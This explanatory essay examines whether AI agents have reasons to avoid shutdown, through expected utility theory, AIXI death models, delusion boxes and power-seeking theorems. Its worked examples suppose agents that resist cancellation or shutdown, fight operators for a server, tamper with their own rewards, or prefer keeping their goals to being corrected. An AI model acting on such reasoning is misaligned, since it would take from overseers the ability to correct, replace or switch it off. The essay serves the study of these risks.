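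State-dependent utilities conflict with another version of expected utility theory, by the statistician Leonard Savage. He wanted to infer people's beliefs and desires from their choices alone. To do this, he assumed that an outcome is equally desirable in every state of the world, but £100 is less useful to a person who is dead than to one who is alive. Describing the outcome more fully, as "£100 to spend while alive", would fix this, but Savage's theory also requires preferences over every pairing of outcomes with states, including one in which a person has £100 to spend while alive in a state where they are dead. Jeffrey's theory avoids such impossible combinations because it covers only propositions that the agent thinks could be true.

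Without Savage's assumption, an agent's attitude to death is harder to infer from its behaviour. A woman who buys no life insurance may think she is unlikely to die soon, or she may not care what she leaves behind. Similarly, a program that ignores an approaching shutdown may not expect it to happen, or it may give being off a high utility.

The model can also conflict with how people feel about death. In a puzzle by the economist Richard Zeckhauser, you have to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, but you can first pay to have one bullet removed. Many people would pay more to remove the only bullet than to remove one of four, because removing the only bullet makes them completely safe. But suppose money is worth nothing to you once you are dead. Removing one bullet of four raises your chance of survival by half, from 2/6 to 3/6, while removing the only bullet raises it by a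 fifth, from 5/6 to 1. Expected utility theory therefore implies that you should pay more when there are four bullets. A purely calculative agent with the same utilities, and with preferences that satisfied the axioms, would do so and would give no extra weight to peace of mind.

### The Epicurean objection

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist death has not come, and once it has come we no longer exist. One can turn this into an objection to the idea that an agent can rank its own non-existence. According to this objection, an agent can rank existing above not existing only if it would be better off existing. But an agent that doesn't exist is neither well nor badly off, so there is nothing to compare existence with.

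This objection assumes that an agent's preferences are about its own welfare, which decision theory does not require. Gallow, for example, represents an agent's desires by giving a number to each way the whole world could be, and a world without the agent can have a number like any other. The cataloguing program compares a world containing 1,000 descriptions with a world containing 600. The program's absence from one of these worlds, and its lack of welfare in both, do not affect the comparison.

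People also rank futures in which they don't exist. A father who buys life insurance prefers a future in which he is dead and his children have money to one in which he is dead and they have none. Few people would call this preference confused.

The Epicurean objection is stronger against agents whose goals are about themselves. Suppose a program's final goal is to maximize the average quality of its remaining hours of operation. If it is switched off now, it has no remaining hours, so the average is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The program can't compare being off with anything else until someone assigns a value to being off. Designers of learning agents face a similar choice when they decide what reward, if any, to assign to being dead.

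Such a program could also leave the two options unranked. That would violate completeness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers don't regard completeness as a requirement of rationality. They hold that rationality governs the judgements an agent makes and doesn't oblige it to compare every pair of options.

Epicurus may be right that death doesn't harm the one who dies. If so, a program's preference for running wouldn't mean that switching it off would harm the program. But the program could still have the preference and act on it.

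### Must capable agents satisfy the axioms?

Some writers on AI risk believe that sufficiently capable agents will satisfy the axioms even if nobody designs them to. They argue that an agent that violates the axioms can lose something and get nothing in return, and that capable agents will avoid this. This reasoning is usually called a *coherence argument*, and Omohundro illustrated it with the agent that drives in circles.

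In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) objects that no theorem supports the first step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the axioms to expected utility, not to guaranteed losses. Arguments that do involve losses rely on further assumptions, and Thornley thinks one of them is probably false.

Thornley illustrates this with completeness. Suppose a program prefers a schedule that runs it for ten hours to one that runs it for nine, but has no preference between either of them and a schedule that turns it off at once. It might swap the ten-hour schedule for immediate shutdown, and then swap that for the nine-hour schedule, losing an hour for nothing. It could easily avoid this by following the rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up ten hours, it would refuse nine. He shows that if the program's strict preferences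 are transitive, and it knows what offers are coming and can plan ahead, the rule never makes it act against its preferences. The most careful arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to this program either.

Some defenders of coherence arguments reply that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly. They use the term for any result showing that agents that avoid a certain kind of self-defeating behaviour are consistent in a certain way. Such results exist, but they don't settle the dispute. Thornley considers the complete class theorem, which connects avoiding needless losses with maximising expected utility, and notes that it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

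Bales is more sympathetic to the argument for completeness, at least as a way of predicting behaviour, but he doubts that capable agents will make themselves fully immune to exploitation. Company boards survive in ruthless markets even though they often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. On a board of three, if Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, each option loses a majority vote to one of the others. Exploitable preferences do an agent little harm unless someone can find and exploit them, and removing them all takes computing power and effort that might be better spent learning to spot fraud.

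Bales accepts only the weaker claim that the risk of exploitation will push advanced AI systems *towards* behaving like expected-utility maximisers, especially in situations they often meet. Grace (2021) also defends such a push in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, against critics who deny that coherence arguments give any reason to expect advanced AI to pursue goals consistently. Tarsney is sceptical of the coherence argument, although he assumes expected-utility maximisation in his own work.

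Even if the coherence argument succeeds completely, it implies little about survival. Bales points out that any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function, because we can give a positive value to whatever the agent did and zero to everything else. The theory therefore fits both a program that fights its operators for control of the server and one that deletes itself. To predict which we will get, we need to know something about the utility functions that AI systems are likely to have. Bales suggests looking at how widely their goals extend. An agent with an open-ended goal, like Omohundro's chess robot, will probably find survival useful.

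## Which goals and rewards give a reason to go on existing?

A designer who chooses an agent's rewards may unintentionally decide whether the agent would rather run or be off. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, worked out how this happens for AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI's full calculation, so it can't be built, but people can prove theorems about it. Martin and colleagues warn that agents people can build may behave differently.

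### Two definitions of death

At each step the agent acts and then receives a *percept*, made up of an observation and a reward. Martin and colleagues define death as the point at which percepts stop. The agent chooses each action in response to the previous percept, so it also stops acting, and death in this sense is non-existence.

Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 70 per cent to one possible next percept, 20 per cent to another and zero to all others. The remaining 10 per cent is the probability it assigns to dying at that step.

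On the second definition, a dead agent keeps receiving percepts but can never leave its current state. It gets the same observation and reward forever, whatever it does. A designer who models death this way has to choose that reward.

Martin and colleagues prove that the two definitions lead to the same behaviour if the reward for being dead is 0. The value of the agent's situation is

$$V = \sum_{e} P(e)\,\bigl[r(e) + \gamma V(\text{after } e)\bigr],$$

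where the sum runs over the percepts *e* that could come next, and *r(e)* is the reward in each. On the first definition, the missing 10 per cent has no percept, so it has no term in the sum. On the second, it has a term equal to 0.1 × 0, which is 0. The totals are the same, so an agent that maximises value makes the same choices.

A purely calculative agent has no concept of death. It adds up the rewards it expects, and the steps after its death contribute nothing to the total. It therefore behaves as if someone had assigned death a reward of zero, which lets it rank its own non-existence against other outcomes.

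### Positive and negative rewards

In Martin and colleagues' model, death is worth 0 to the agent, so whether the agent avoids it depends on what its other actions are worth. They prove two theorems about an agent that knows exactly how its environment works. If its rewards are never negative and at least one action is worth more than 0, the agent will not take an action that is certain to kill it immediately. If its rewards are always negative and such a fatal action is available, the agent will take it.

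Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.2 at every step while it runs, with a discount factor of 0.9. Running forever is worth 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 2, and shutting down now is worth 0. Now suppose the designers subtract 1 from its rewards.

| Change to the rewards | Running forever | Dying now | The agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | Running |
| Subtract 1 from each reward while running | −8 | 0 | Dying |
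| Subtract 1 from the reward for being dead as well | −8 | −10 | Running |

Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally makes no difference to a learning agent, because it lowers the total for every option equally. But in the second row, the agent can avoid the subtraction by dying. In the third row, dying doesn't avoid it, so running is ahead by 2, as it was at the start.

Martin and colleagues conclude that the range of rewards in a sense determines how strongly such an agent tries to preserve itself. Death is the worst possible outcome for the agent if rewards run from 0 to 1, and the best if they run from −1 to 0. They tentatively suggest that designers could use this to make a dangerous agent end itself, an idea related to later proposals for agents that prefer to be shut down.

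Many tasks mix positive and negative rewards, so neither theorem applies to them. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes in a maze and gains 50 at the exit, with no discounting. If the exit is 20 steps away, the robot scores 30 points by carrying on. If the exit is 60 steps away, it scores −10 by carrying on, and would do better to switch itself off at the entrance if being off scores 0. The designers may have added the penalty only to make the robot hurry.

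The first theorem also covers only *certain* death. An agent whose rewards are all positive can still choose to risk death. In an example adapted from *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 50 per cent chance that the agent dies before receiving the reward. The first step's reward counts for half its value, the second step's for a quarter, and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. But if the risky action gave a reward of 4, always taking it would be worth 4/3, and the agent should accept a 50 per cent chance of death at every step.

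### Death or ignorance?

AIXI's probabilities add up to less than 1 because some of the programs it considers eventually stop producing percepts, and no general method can identify and remove them all. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying.

Wyeth and Hutter, one of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, question this. They know of no strong argument that the shortfall tends to match a real chance of death. A program that stops producing output may just be a hypothesis that makes no further predictions, in which case the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next.

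An agent can handle such ignorance by assuming the worst. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the worst that can follow is a reward of 0 forever. That is worth the same as death was before, so the agent behaves the same way. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the worst is −1 forever, which is worth −10 with a discount factor of 0.9. For an agent that gets −0.8 a step while running, continuing to run is worth −8, so it keeps running and death no longer attracts it as it did in the second row of the table.

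Assuming the worst can lead an agent to take risks. In Wyeth and Hutter's original environment, the rewards are 1 and 2, so an agent that assumes the worst still expects at least 1 per step after the percepts it can predict run out. This raises the value of always taking the risky action from 2/3 to 4/3, and the agent takes it. If the missing probability really was a chance of death, this is a serious mistake.

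Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. They also define a more general AIXI that can assign a utility to any history, including one that ends, so a designer can give death whatever value seems right. The zero in the theorems is therefore a modelling choice that rational agents in general don't have to make.

### What an agent learns by surviving

AIXI doesn't know its environment in advance, so it has to estimate its chance of dying. Martin and colleagues prove that, as AIXI goes on surviving, this estimate tends to zero for the course of action it is following, however dangerous the environment is.

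To see why, suppose a simpler agent starts out thinking that its environment is equally likely to be safe or to give it a 10 per cent chance of dying at each step. It therefore puts its chance of dying at the next step at 5 per cent. If the environment is in fact dangerous, the agent has about a 12 per cent chance of surviving 20 steps. If it does survive, it will think there is only an 11 per cent chance that the environment is dangerous, and it will put its chance of dying at the next step at about 1 per cent. Only its own death could prove that the environment is dangerous, and it can't learn from that.

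This could weaken an agent's reason to protect itself, because precautions are worth less to an agent that thinks it is safe. But the result doesn't extend to actions the agent never tries. In another of Martin and colleagues' examples, one action is always safe and the other amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never gets evidence that jumping is harmless. It can be sure that it will live forever if it keeps taking the safe action, and still believe that jumping would kill it.

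### Agents that can fake their rewards

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what agents like AIXI would do if they could tamper with their rewards instead of earning them. They imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its inputs before it reads them. They argued that a reward-maximising agent would use the box to give itself the top reward of 1 at every step.

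Next, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's program. In the case they analyse, the program either stays as it is or becomes a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the box to output 0. The agent therefore gets 1 at each step while its program is intact, and 0 afterwards. They compare this agent with a *survival agent*, whose utility is 1 for each step at which its program is unchanged and 0 otherwise. Both agents maximise the same quantity, so they have the same best policy.

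If the cataloguing program can award itself a point at every step without doing any work, finishing the catalogue doesn't change its score, and it has as much reason to keep running afterwards as before. An observer can then no longer wait for the task to end to find out whether an agent is maximising reward or has survival as its final goal.

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" backed by "arguments" and offer few formal proofs. Their statement about survival covers a special case, and it assumes that the agent already knows its environment and cares about the reward signal itself. Hibbard argues that designers can avoid self-delusion by defining an agent's utility over its model of the environment. A cataloguing program designed this way would gain nothing by feeding itself a false report that the job was done, because its model would still include photographs without descriptions.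 It would have a reason to survive only while some photographs still needed descriptions.

Ring and Orseau found one agent that wouldn't rely on the box, a knowledge-seeker whose utility rises as it rules out hypotheses about its environment. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau explained that an agent can fake rewards by manipulating its inputs but can't fake knowledge. The knowledge-seeker still protects its program, since it would learn little as a simpleton, but it also has to go on finding things out.

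An agent that cares only about survival might learn very little. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent tries a certain action, then restores the program. Once the agent considers it likely enough that it is in such an environment, it never tries the action again. It therefore won't find out if the danger later goes away, and it may miss information that would have helped it survive.

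### Desires that depend on being alive

Philosophers distinguish ends that give someone a reason to go on living from ends that don't. The distinction comes from "The Makropulos Case", a 1973 essay by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Its example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play who takes an elixir that keeps her at age 42. After 300 years she is bored, and nothing she wants gives her a reason to go on living.

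Williams called a desire *categorical* if it gives a person a reason to be alive, as wanting to finish a book or to see one's children grow up might. A *conditional* desire is a desire for something provided one is alive. Gorman (2016) gives the example of wanting to keep wearing youthful clothing if one lives into one's nineties. Someone can want this very much without having any reason to reach ninety. Wanting to eat whenever one is hungry likewise gives no reason to stay alive.

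Course notes on Williams from Pomona College suggest that someone with only conditional desires would be very close to indifferent between living and dying. For example, a person who wants only to avoid suffering could satisfy that desire by living without pain or by dying.

The phrase "very close" obscures a difference that matters to an agent that maximises expected utility. Suppose the cataloguing program's only goal is to write no false descriptions, and it gives each false description a utility of −1. A flawless run and being off both score 0. But if the program expects to get 2 photographs in every 100 wrong, describing the remaining 400 has an expected utility of −8, so it should stop at once. The program is in the same position as Martin and colleagues' agent with negative rewards, although a designer might well consider "never write anything false" a harmless instruction.

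A conditional desire can also be interpreted more narrowly, as ranking only the futures in which one is alive. The program then prefers running accurately to running inaccurately but doesn't rank either against being off, so it has no reason to stop or to continue. The designers would have to build the program without that comparison, because scoring being off as 0 would return them to the first interpretation.

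Adding a categorical goal gives the program a reason to finish. If it also gets a reward of 0.1 for each photograph it describes, the net reward for describing all 400 is 40 − 8 = 32.

Even a categorical desire doesn't always give a reason to stay alive. A father who buys life insurance has a reason to live if he can help his children in person, but perhaps not otherwise. Likewise, an artificial agent's goal may be about the world after the agent is gone and still give it no reason to survive. Whether the agent has a reason to keep running depends on whether it would make a difference to the goal by doing so, and for how long.

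### How long the reason lasts

Calculating decimal places of pi indefinitely, one of Bostrom's examples, is an open-ended goal because there is always another digit. If a program gets one point per digit and has a discount factor of 0.99, the digits ahead of it are worth 100 points today and will still be worth 100 points in a thousand years. The cataloguing program's reason to survive, by contrast, shrinks as it works. With the same discount factor, its remaining photographs are worth about 98 points when there are 400 left, 63 when there are 100, and 10 when there are 10.

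A program that writes live subtitles for a television broadcast ending at ten o'clock has a time-limited goal. It may have a strong reason to stay on at five to ten, but it has none at five past, even if it did the job badly, because it can no longer improve the broadcast. A short planning horizon is different from a time limit. Ring and Orseau's reward-maximising agent counts rewards only up to a fixed number of steps ahead, but this window moves forward with the agent. If it looks 100 steps ahead today, it will also look 100 steps ahead tomorrow, so it never reaches the end of the window.

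The limit also has to apply to the agent's goal. Suppose the subtitling program's goal is for viewers to be able to read its subtitles for as long as the recording exists. After it finishes writing at ten, it might still have a reason to keep running to protect the file.

Some goals can be fully achieved. Suppose a program has to find the factors of a large number and email them to a mathematician. Once the mathematician has them, the program has no further reason to keep running. But it may not be certain that the email arrived. If success is worth 10 and the program assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the email having gone astray, staying on to send it again is worth up to 0.01. That is enough to keep the program running if running is free, but a small electricity charge of, say, 0.02 would make it stop.

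One agent that Ring and Orseau study has an achievable goal, which it can reach at most once. Its utility is 1 at the moment it reaches the goal and 0 at every other time. They argue that this agent too would use the delusion box, perhaps after finding a safe place to do so, and their conclusion groups it with the agents that become "mere survival agents". The last claim seems too strong, because once the box has produced the inputs that count as success, the agent has nothing left to gain and so has no reason to protect itself.

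The way a designer scores an achievable goal can give an agent a continuing reason to survive. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that gets a reward only once, the first time it takes a certain action. If it acts at step *t*, it gets 1 − 1/*t*, and it doesn't discount the future. It would get 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10, and 0.99 at step 100. It should take the action eventually, but waiting one more step is always better, so an agent that could complete its goal at any moment always has a reason to survive a little longer. Wyeth and Hutter use the example to make a different point, that some utility functions have no best policy.

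A self-ending goal is one that includes the agent's own end. An example is a program whose job is to erase everything on an old laptop, itself included, before the owner gives it away. The program needs to keep running until it has erased all the other files, so it has an instrumental reason to resist being stopped before then, just as the coffee robot does. Once only its own files are left, the same goal gives it a reason to erase them.

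Finally, a delegable goal is one that somebody else can achieve. Suppose a program watches the water level in a reservoir and has to raise the alarm if there is a flood, with a 99 per cent chance of succeeding. If it is the only monitor, switching it off reduces that chance to zero. If there is a second, equally good monitor that fails independently, the chance of an alarm is 99.99 per cent with both running and 99 per cent with one, so the first monitor adds less than one percentage point. With a third and fourth monitor, its contribution would be so small that it would justify almost no effort to stay on.

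Delegation works well here because one alarm is enough. It works less well for goals that have no upper limit. Two computers can calculate more digits of pi than one, so an agent built to calculate pi still has a reason to keep running when a second computer is doing the same. Delegation also doesn't work for an agent whose goal is to do the job itself. Agents that maximise their own rewards are usually in that position, because an agent that has been turned off receives none of the reward its stand-in earns.

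### Copies and successors

If operators plan to copy an agent to a new machine and delete the original, what an agent that maximises its own rewards should do depends partly on whether it would survive. In *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*, Orseau (2014) analysed two related choices for agents with unlimited computing power. The agent decides whether to let someone copy it to a second location, either with both copies kept or knowing that one will then be deleted. He found that the decision depends on what the agent takes its future to be, which depends on how its designers define its value function.

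Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.2 per step on its present machine, which totals 2 with a discount factor of 0.9. On a faster machine, it would get 0.3 per step, which totals 3. To move it, the operators would copy it to the faster machine and then delete the original. If the agent's value function counts only the rewards received on the present machine, moving is worth 0 and the agent should refuse. If it counts the rewards of any copy that has the agent's memories, moving is worth 3 and the agent should accept. The reasoning is sound in both cases, but the two value functions define the agent's future differently, and instrumental rationality does not determine which definition is correct.

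The cataloguing program's goal is about the catalogue, so its decision depends only on whether the copy will finish the job, not on the answer to this question.

A successor doesn't have to be a copy, as long as it pursues the same goal. Suppose finishing the catalogue is worth 1 to the program and stopping at 600 photographs is worth 0.3. The operators are considering three options for this evening.

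| What the operators do | Chance of a complete catalogue | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the program and install a better one with the same goal | 95% | 0.965 |
| Leave the program alone | 90% | 0.93 |
| Keep the program but change its goal to sorting invoices | 0% | 0.3 |

The program ranks its own deletion first and surviving with a different goal last. This is why Bostrom thinks that keeping the goal can matter more than the agent's survival, although philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. He adds that survival may seem to matter more than keeping goals for people only because survival is usually one of our final goals.

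Bostrom imagines a population of programs that swap memories, download skills and redesign their own minds. It might be hard to say where one such agent ends and another begins. He suggests that, for some purposes, it could make more sense to tell them apart by their final values than by their bodies or memories. If we counted agents this way, keeping the same goal would be a large part of their survival, and "the agent wants to survive" would mean nearly the same thing as "the agent wants its goal to have a future".

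A successor removes an agent's reason to survive only if the successor will run, which depends on why the operators are switching the agent off. If they are replacing old hardware, they will probably start a copy of the cataloguing program on the new machine, so the program has little reason to interfere. If the library has cancelled the catalogue, they will switch off every copy and won't install a successor. A program whose only goal is to maintain the catalogue could therefore cooperate with every upgrade for years and still have a strong reason to resist the cancellation.

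## Would most possible reward functions favour avoiding shutdown?

Someone who knows an agent's reward function can often work out whether it does better by staying on or shutting down. But the reward function may be unknown, because nobody has built the agent yet or because training gave it a goal its designers didn't intend. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) therefore compared how many of the possible reward functions in a given environment make it best to stay on with how many make it best to shut down.

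They used the *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The environment is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state or the probabilities of several possible next states. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent receives whenever it is in that state. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected sum of discounted rewards.

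### One end state against three

Suppose a robot has two possible moves. The first switches it off permanently. The second takes it to a junction, where it chooses the library, the workshop or the greenhouse and then stays in that room forever. Being off is also a state, so it too gives a reward at every later step. If the robot hardly discounts the future, only these lasting rewards matter, and it should head for whichever of the four states has the highest reward.

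The table starts with a reward function that favours shutdown, then swaps the reward for being off with the reward for each room in turn.

| Reward function | Off | Library | Workshop | Greenhouse | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Shut down |
| Swap off and library | 6 | 10 | 3 | 1 | Junction |
| Swap off and workshop | 3 | 6 | 10 | 1 | Junction |
| Swap off and greenhouse | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 | Junction |

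Every reward function that favours shutdown has three partners like these that favour the junction, and no two shutdown-favouring functions share a partner. Four different rewards can go to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown is best in 6 of them and the junction in 18. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best with probability 1/4.

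The library is also best with probability only 1/4, so the robot has no particular aversion to being off. Shutdown is usually not the best choice because it rules out three alternatives, while going to the junction rules out only one.

Turner and colleagues prove a more general result that doesn't need a probability distribution. It applies to all the functions that can be made by shuffling any one reward function's values among the states. If the options that follow one action include a relabelled copy of the options that follow another, and the agent can't reach either set by any other route, then at least as many of these functions favour the first action as favour the second. By "most" they mean "at least as many", which allows a tie.

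They also prove that agents which maximise their long-run average reward tend not to end up in any one particular state where they could stay forever. For instance, such a robot will tend not to idle forever at one particular spot in a room, though it may well pass through that spot. It can't pass through the off state, because it could never leave, so it has to avoid shutdown to end up anywhere else. In Pac-Man, one move might take the player straight into a ghost while the others leave thousands of possible endings open. For most reward functions it is best to dodge the ghost, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring system.

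### How much discounting matters

The figure of 1/4 depends on the robot's patience. The junction has a reward too, which the robot collects once on its way through. Suppose all five rewards are drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. Shutdown is best when

$$r_{\text{off}} > (1-\gamma)\,r_{\text{junction}} + \gamma \max(r_{\text{library}}, r_{\text{workshop}}, r_{\text{greenhouse}}).$$

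The average reward at the junction is 1/2, and the average of the highest of three draws is 3/4. The chance that shutdown is best therefore works out at

$$1 - \left[(1-\gamma)\tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma\,\tfrac{3}{4}\right] = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{\gamma}{4}.$$

A robot that cares only about the next step (γ = 0) is equally likely to favour shutdown or the junction. At γ = 0.9, a robot has a 27.5 per cent chance of favouring shutdown, and this chance approaches 25 per cent as γ approaches 1.

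A very patient agent also gives little weight to a one-off loss of reward from avoiding shutdown, as the chess robot did with ten years of games ahead of it. Such a loss doesn't change an agent's long-run average reward, so results about agents that maximise that average don't account for it.

### Survival or choice?

Turner and colleagues describe avoiding shutdown as a way of seeking power. They define a state's power as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions and excluding the reward for already being there. With the same uniform rewards, being off has a power of 1/2 and the junction has 3/4. In this model, staying on gives the agent more power than being off only if it leaves the agent with choices. A robot locked in a cupboard forever, fully awake but with nothing to choose, would also have a power of 1/2.

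Suppose a spinning wheel, instead of the robot, picks the room. Going to the junction then gives the robot the average of the three rooms' rewards, and shutdown is best half the time, even though there are still three rooms and only one way to be off.

Moving to a state with more power isn't always the best choice for the agent. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the second action is optimal for two thirds of reward functions.

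Thorstad uses the link between power and choice against the argument. He replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave, doing harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states, the state with the highest reward is in Dreamland with probability 9/12, so most reward functions now favour going in.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive replies. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them alike. He has some sympathy for the second reply, but points out that it gives up the style of argument used to show that most agents would avoid shutdown.

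The second reply seems right, and it also applies to the rooms. If the nine dream states share one reward, Dreamland has a one-in-four chance of being best, the same as shutdown had. If the library, workshop and greenhouse also share one reward, because the robot's goal has nothing to do with rooms, the chance rises to a half. The odds depend on how many outcomes the agent values differently on each side of the choice, which a diagram of the environment doesn't show.

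### Agents that don't maximise

Real agents are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption of optimality. They consider any procedure whose decisions depend on settings, such as a reward function. The procedure is *retargetable* from death to survival if, whenever its settings lead it to die, rearranging them can lead it to survive. If *n* different rearrangements do this without ever producing the same settings twice, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to survival as to death. The robot at the junction has three such rearrangements, which fits the 18 to 6 above.

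Their example is a game of Pac-Man that ends when the player dies, eats a cherry or eats an apple. These endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A player that always picks the best ending dies in two of the six possible orders, as does one that always picks the worst. A player that picks an ending at random dies a third of the time.

So all three players usually survive, although only the first is instrumentally rational and the last doesn't act on any preference. Turner and Tadepalli's result is weaker evidence about rationality than the earlier theorem because it covers many more kinds of agent. An agent can tend to survive simply because more of the available endings involve surviving.

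A procedure isn't retargetable if it does the same thing whatever its settings, and a system may not be retargetable because it isn't capable enough. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player collects treasure from many rooms. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, doesn't learn to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for treasure can't get it to other rooms. An algorithm that explores better can learn to fetch either the key in the first room or a sword from another, so swapping the rewards for these items changes where it goes. Turner and Tadepalli expect more impressive algorithms to be more retargetable, and speculate that advanced training will therefore produce agents that seek power under most reward functions.

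### Rewards for acts and for whole histories

Most reward functions can favour shutdown instead if rewards depend on something other than states. In Montezuma's Revenge the player has five possible first actions, and Turner and Tadepalli imagine that every action except climbing down the ladder is fatal. If rewards depend on where the player ends up, most reward functions favour climbing down. If the agent is instead rewarded for the first action itself, such as jumping or walking left, a fatal action is best with probability 4/5. Turner and Tadepalli find agents rewarded for actions less worrying but also less useful, since people usually want an AI system to produce results.

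Their framework also allows utilities to attach to a whole history, which is everything that happens from start to finish. Suppose the robot will make ten more choices between two actions if it keeps running. That gives 1,024 possible histories, compared with one if it shuts down. If each history has an independently drawn utility, shutdown has a 1 in 1,025 chance of being best.

If the modeller also records which of two useless buttons the robot "chooses" at each step after shutdown, there are 1,024 histories in which it shuts down and 1,024 in which it stays on. The chance that shutdown is best rises to a half. The robot's situation is the same in both models, so the increase comes entirely from how the modeller records what happens after shutdown.

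Histories can also include what people have asked the agent to do. Thorstad compares an agent with his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but would rather drop it when told to. A robot might likewise prefer to keep running if nobody objects, but prefer to stop if asked. A reward for ending up in the library or being off can't express this preference unless the state also records the request. Designers would try to give an agent this kind of preference, but adding histories to the model only makes it possible, not common.

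### Rewards that fit the training

Training rules out many possible reward functions, so an AI system's goals are not a random draw from all of them. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask what the remaining reward functions favour. They call a reward function *training-compatible* if everything the agent did in training was optimal according to it.

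More than one reward function is usually consistent with an agent's training. In a game called CoinRun, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. A reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end both fit that training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar consider an agent in a new situation from which it can't get back to any state it saw in training. It can shut down, which gives a reward once, or go on to *recurrent* states, which it can visit again and again. Suppose shutdown is worth 10, a recurrent state is worth 2 a visit, and γ is 0.75. If the agent goes straight to the recurrent state and stays there, its visits are worth

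$$2 \times (1 + 0.75 + 0.75^2 + \cdots) = 2 \times 4 = 8,$$

so shutting down is better. After a swap, shutdown is worth 2 and the recurrent state is worth 10 × 4 = 40. A reward function that favoured shutdown now opposes it. The new function still fits the training, because the swap changes only the rewards of states the agent has never visited.

This works for every recurrent state whose discounted visits add up to more than 1. If the robot took ten steps to reach the state, the discounted visits would add up to only about 0.3 at this discount factor, so a swap might not change the decision. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that if *n* recurrent states qualify, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the training-compatible functions favour avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, that is 90 per cent.

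Shutdown is much less attractive in Krakovna and Kramar's model, which gives the reward for being off only once, than in Turner and colleagues' model, which gives it at every step. If the robot at the junction gets this reward only once, its chance of favouring shutdown at γ = 0.99 falls from about 25 per cent to less than one in a million. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. If every reward were negative, shutdown would be attractive because the robot would get one negative reward and then none, which is the reason Martin and colleagues found with AIXI.

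### Are all of these rewards equally likely?

To turn a share of reward functions into a prediction about an agent, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to pick any of the compatible functions. They list this among their simplifying assumptions and call for research on how likely it is to hold.

Thorstad thinks it is plainly false that every reward function compatible with an agent's training is equally likely. He imagines an agent that comes across an unattended albino snake, the first it has seen. If the assumption were true, nothing the agent had learned about theft would make it less likely to steal the snake, and each additional bad option, such as using the snake to scare children, would make it less likely to walk away. But trained systems learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, so an agent that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't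 steal an albino one. Similarly, an agent that had learned to respect requests to shut down could apply what it had learned in a new place.

A small example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose ten reward functions fit the training, and nine of them favour avoiding shutdown. If all ten are equally likely, the agent has a 90 per cent chance of being averse to shutdown. If training makes the tenth function 27 times as likely as each of the others, that chance falls to 25 per cent, even though nine of the ten functions still favour avoiding shutdown.

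CoinRun supports both sides to some extent. The agent learned the wrong goal from rewards that were correct throughout training, so good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. But the goal it learned, running to the end of the level, was simple and fit everything it had seen. If its goal had been picked at random from all the reward functions that fit, it might just as well have gone to some arbitrary spot in the new level. Predicting its mistake would require knowing which features the training made easy to learn.

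Thorstad accepts that training may give systems too little experience of shutdown requests, and that including more of these requests could make the systems safer. This is a reason to examine what a particular system has learned, and Krakovna and Kramar's theorem can't replace that examination.

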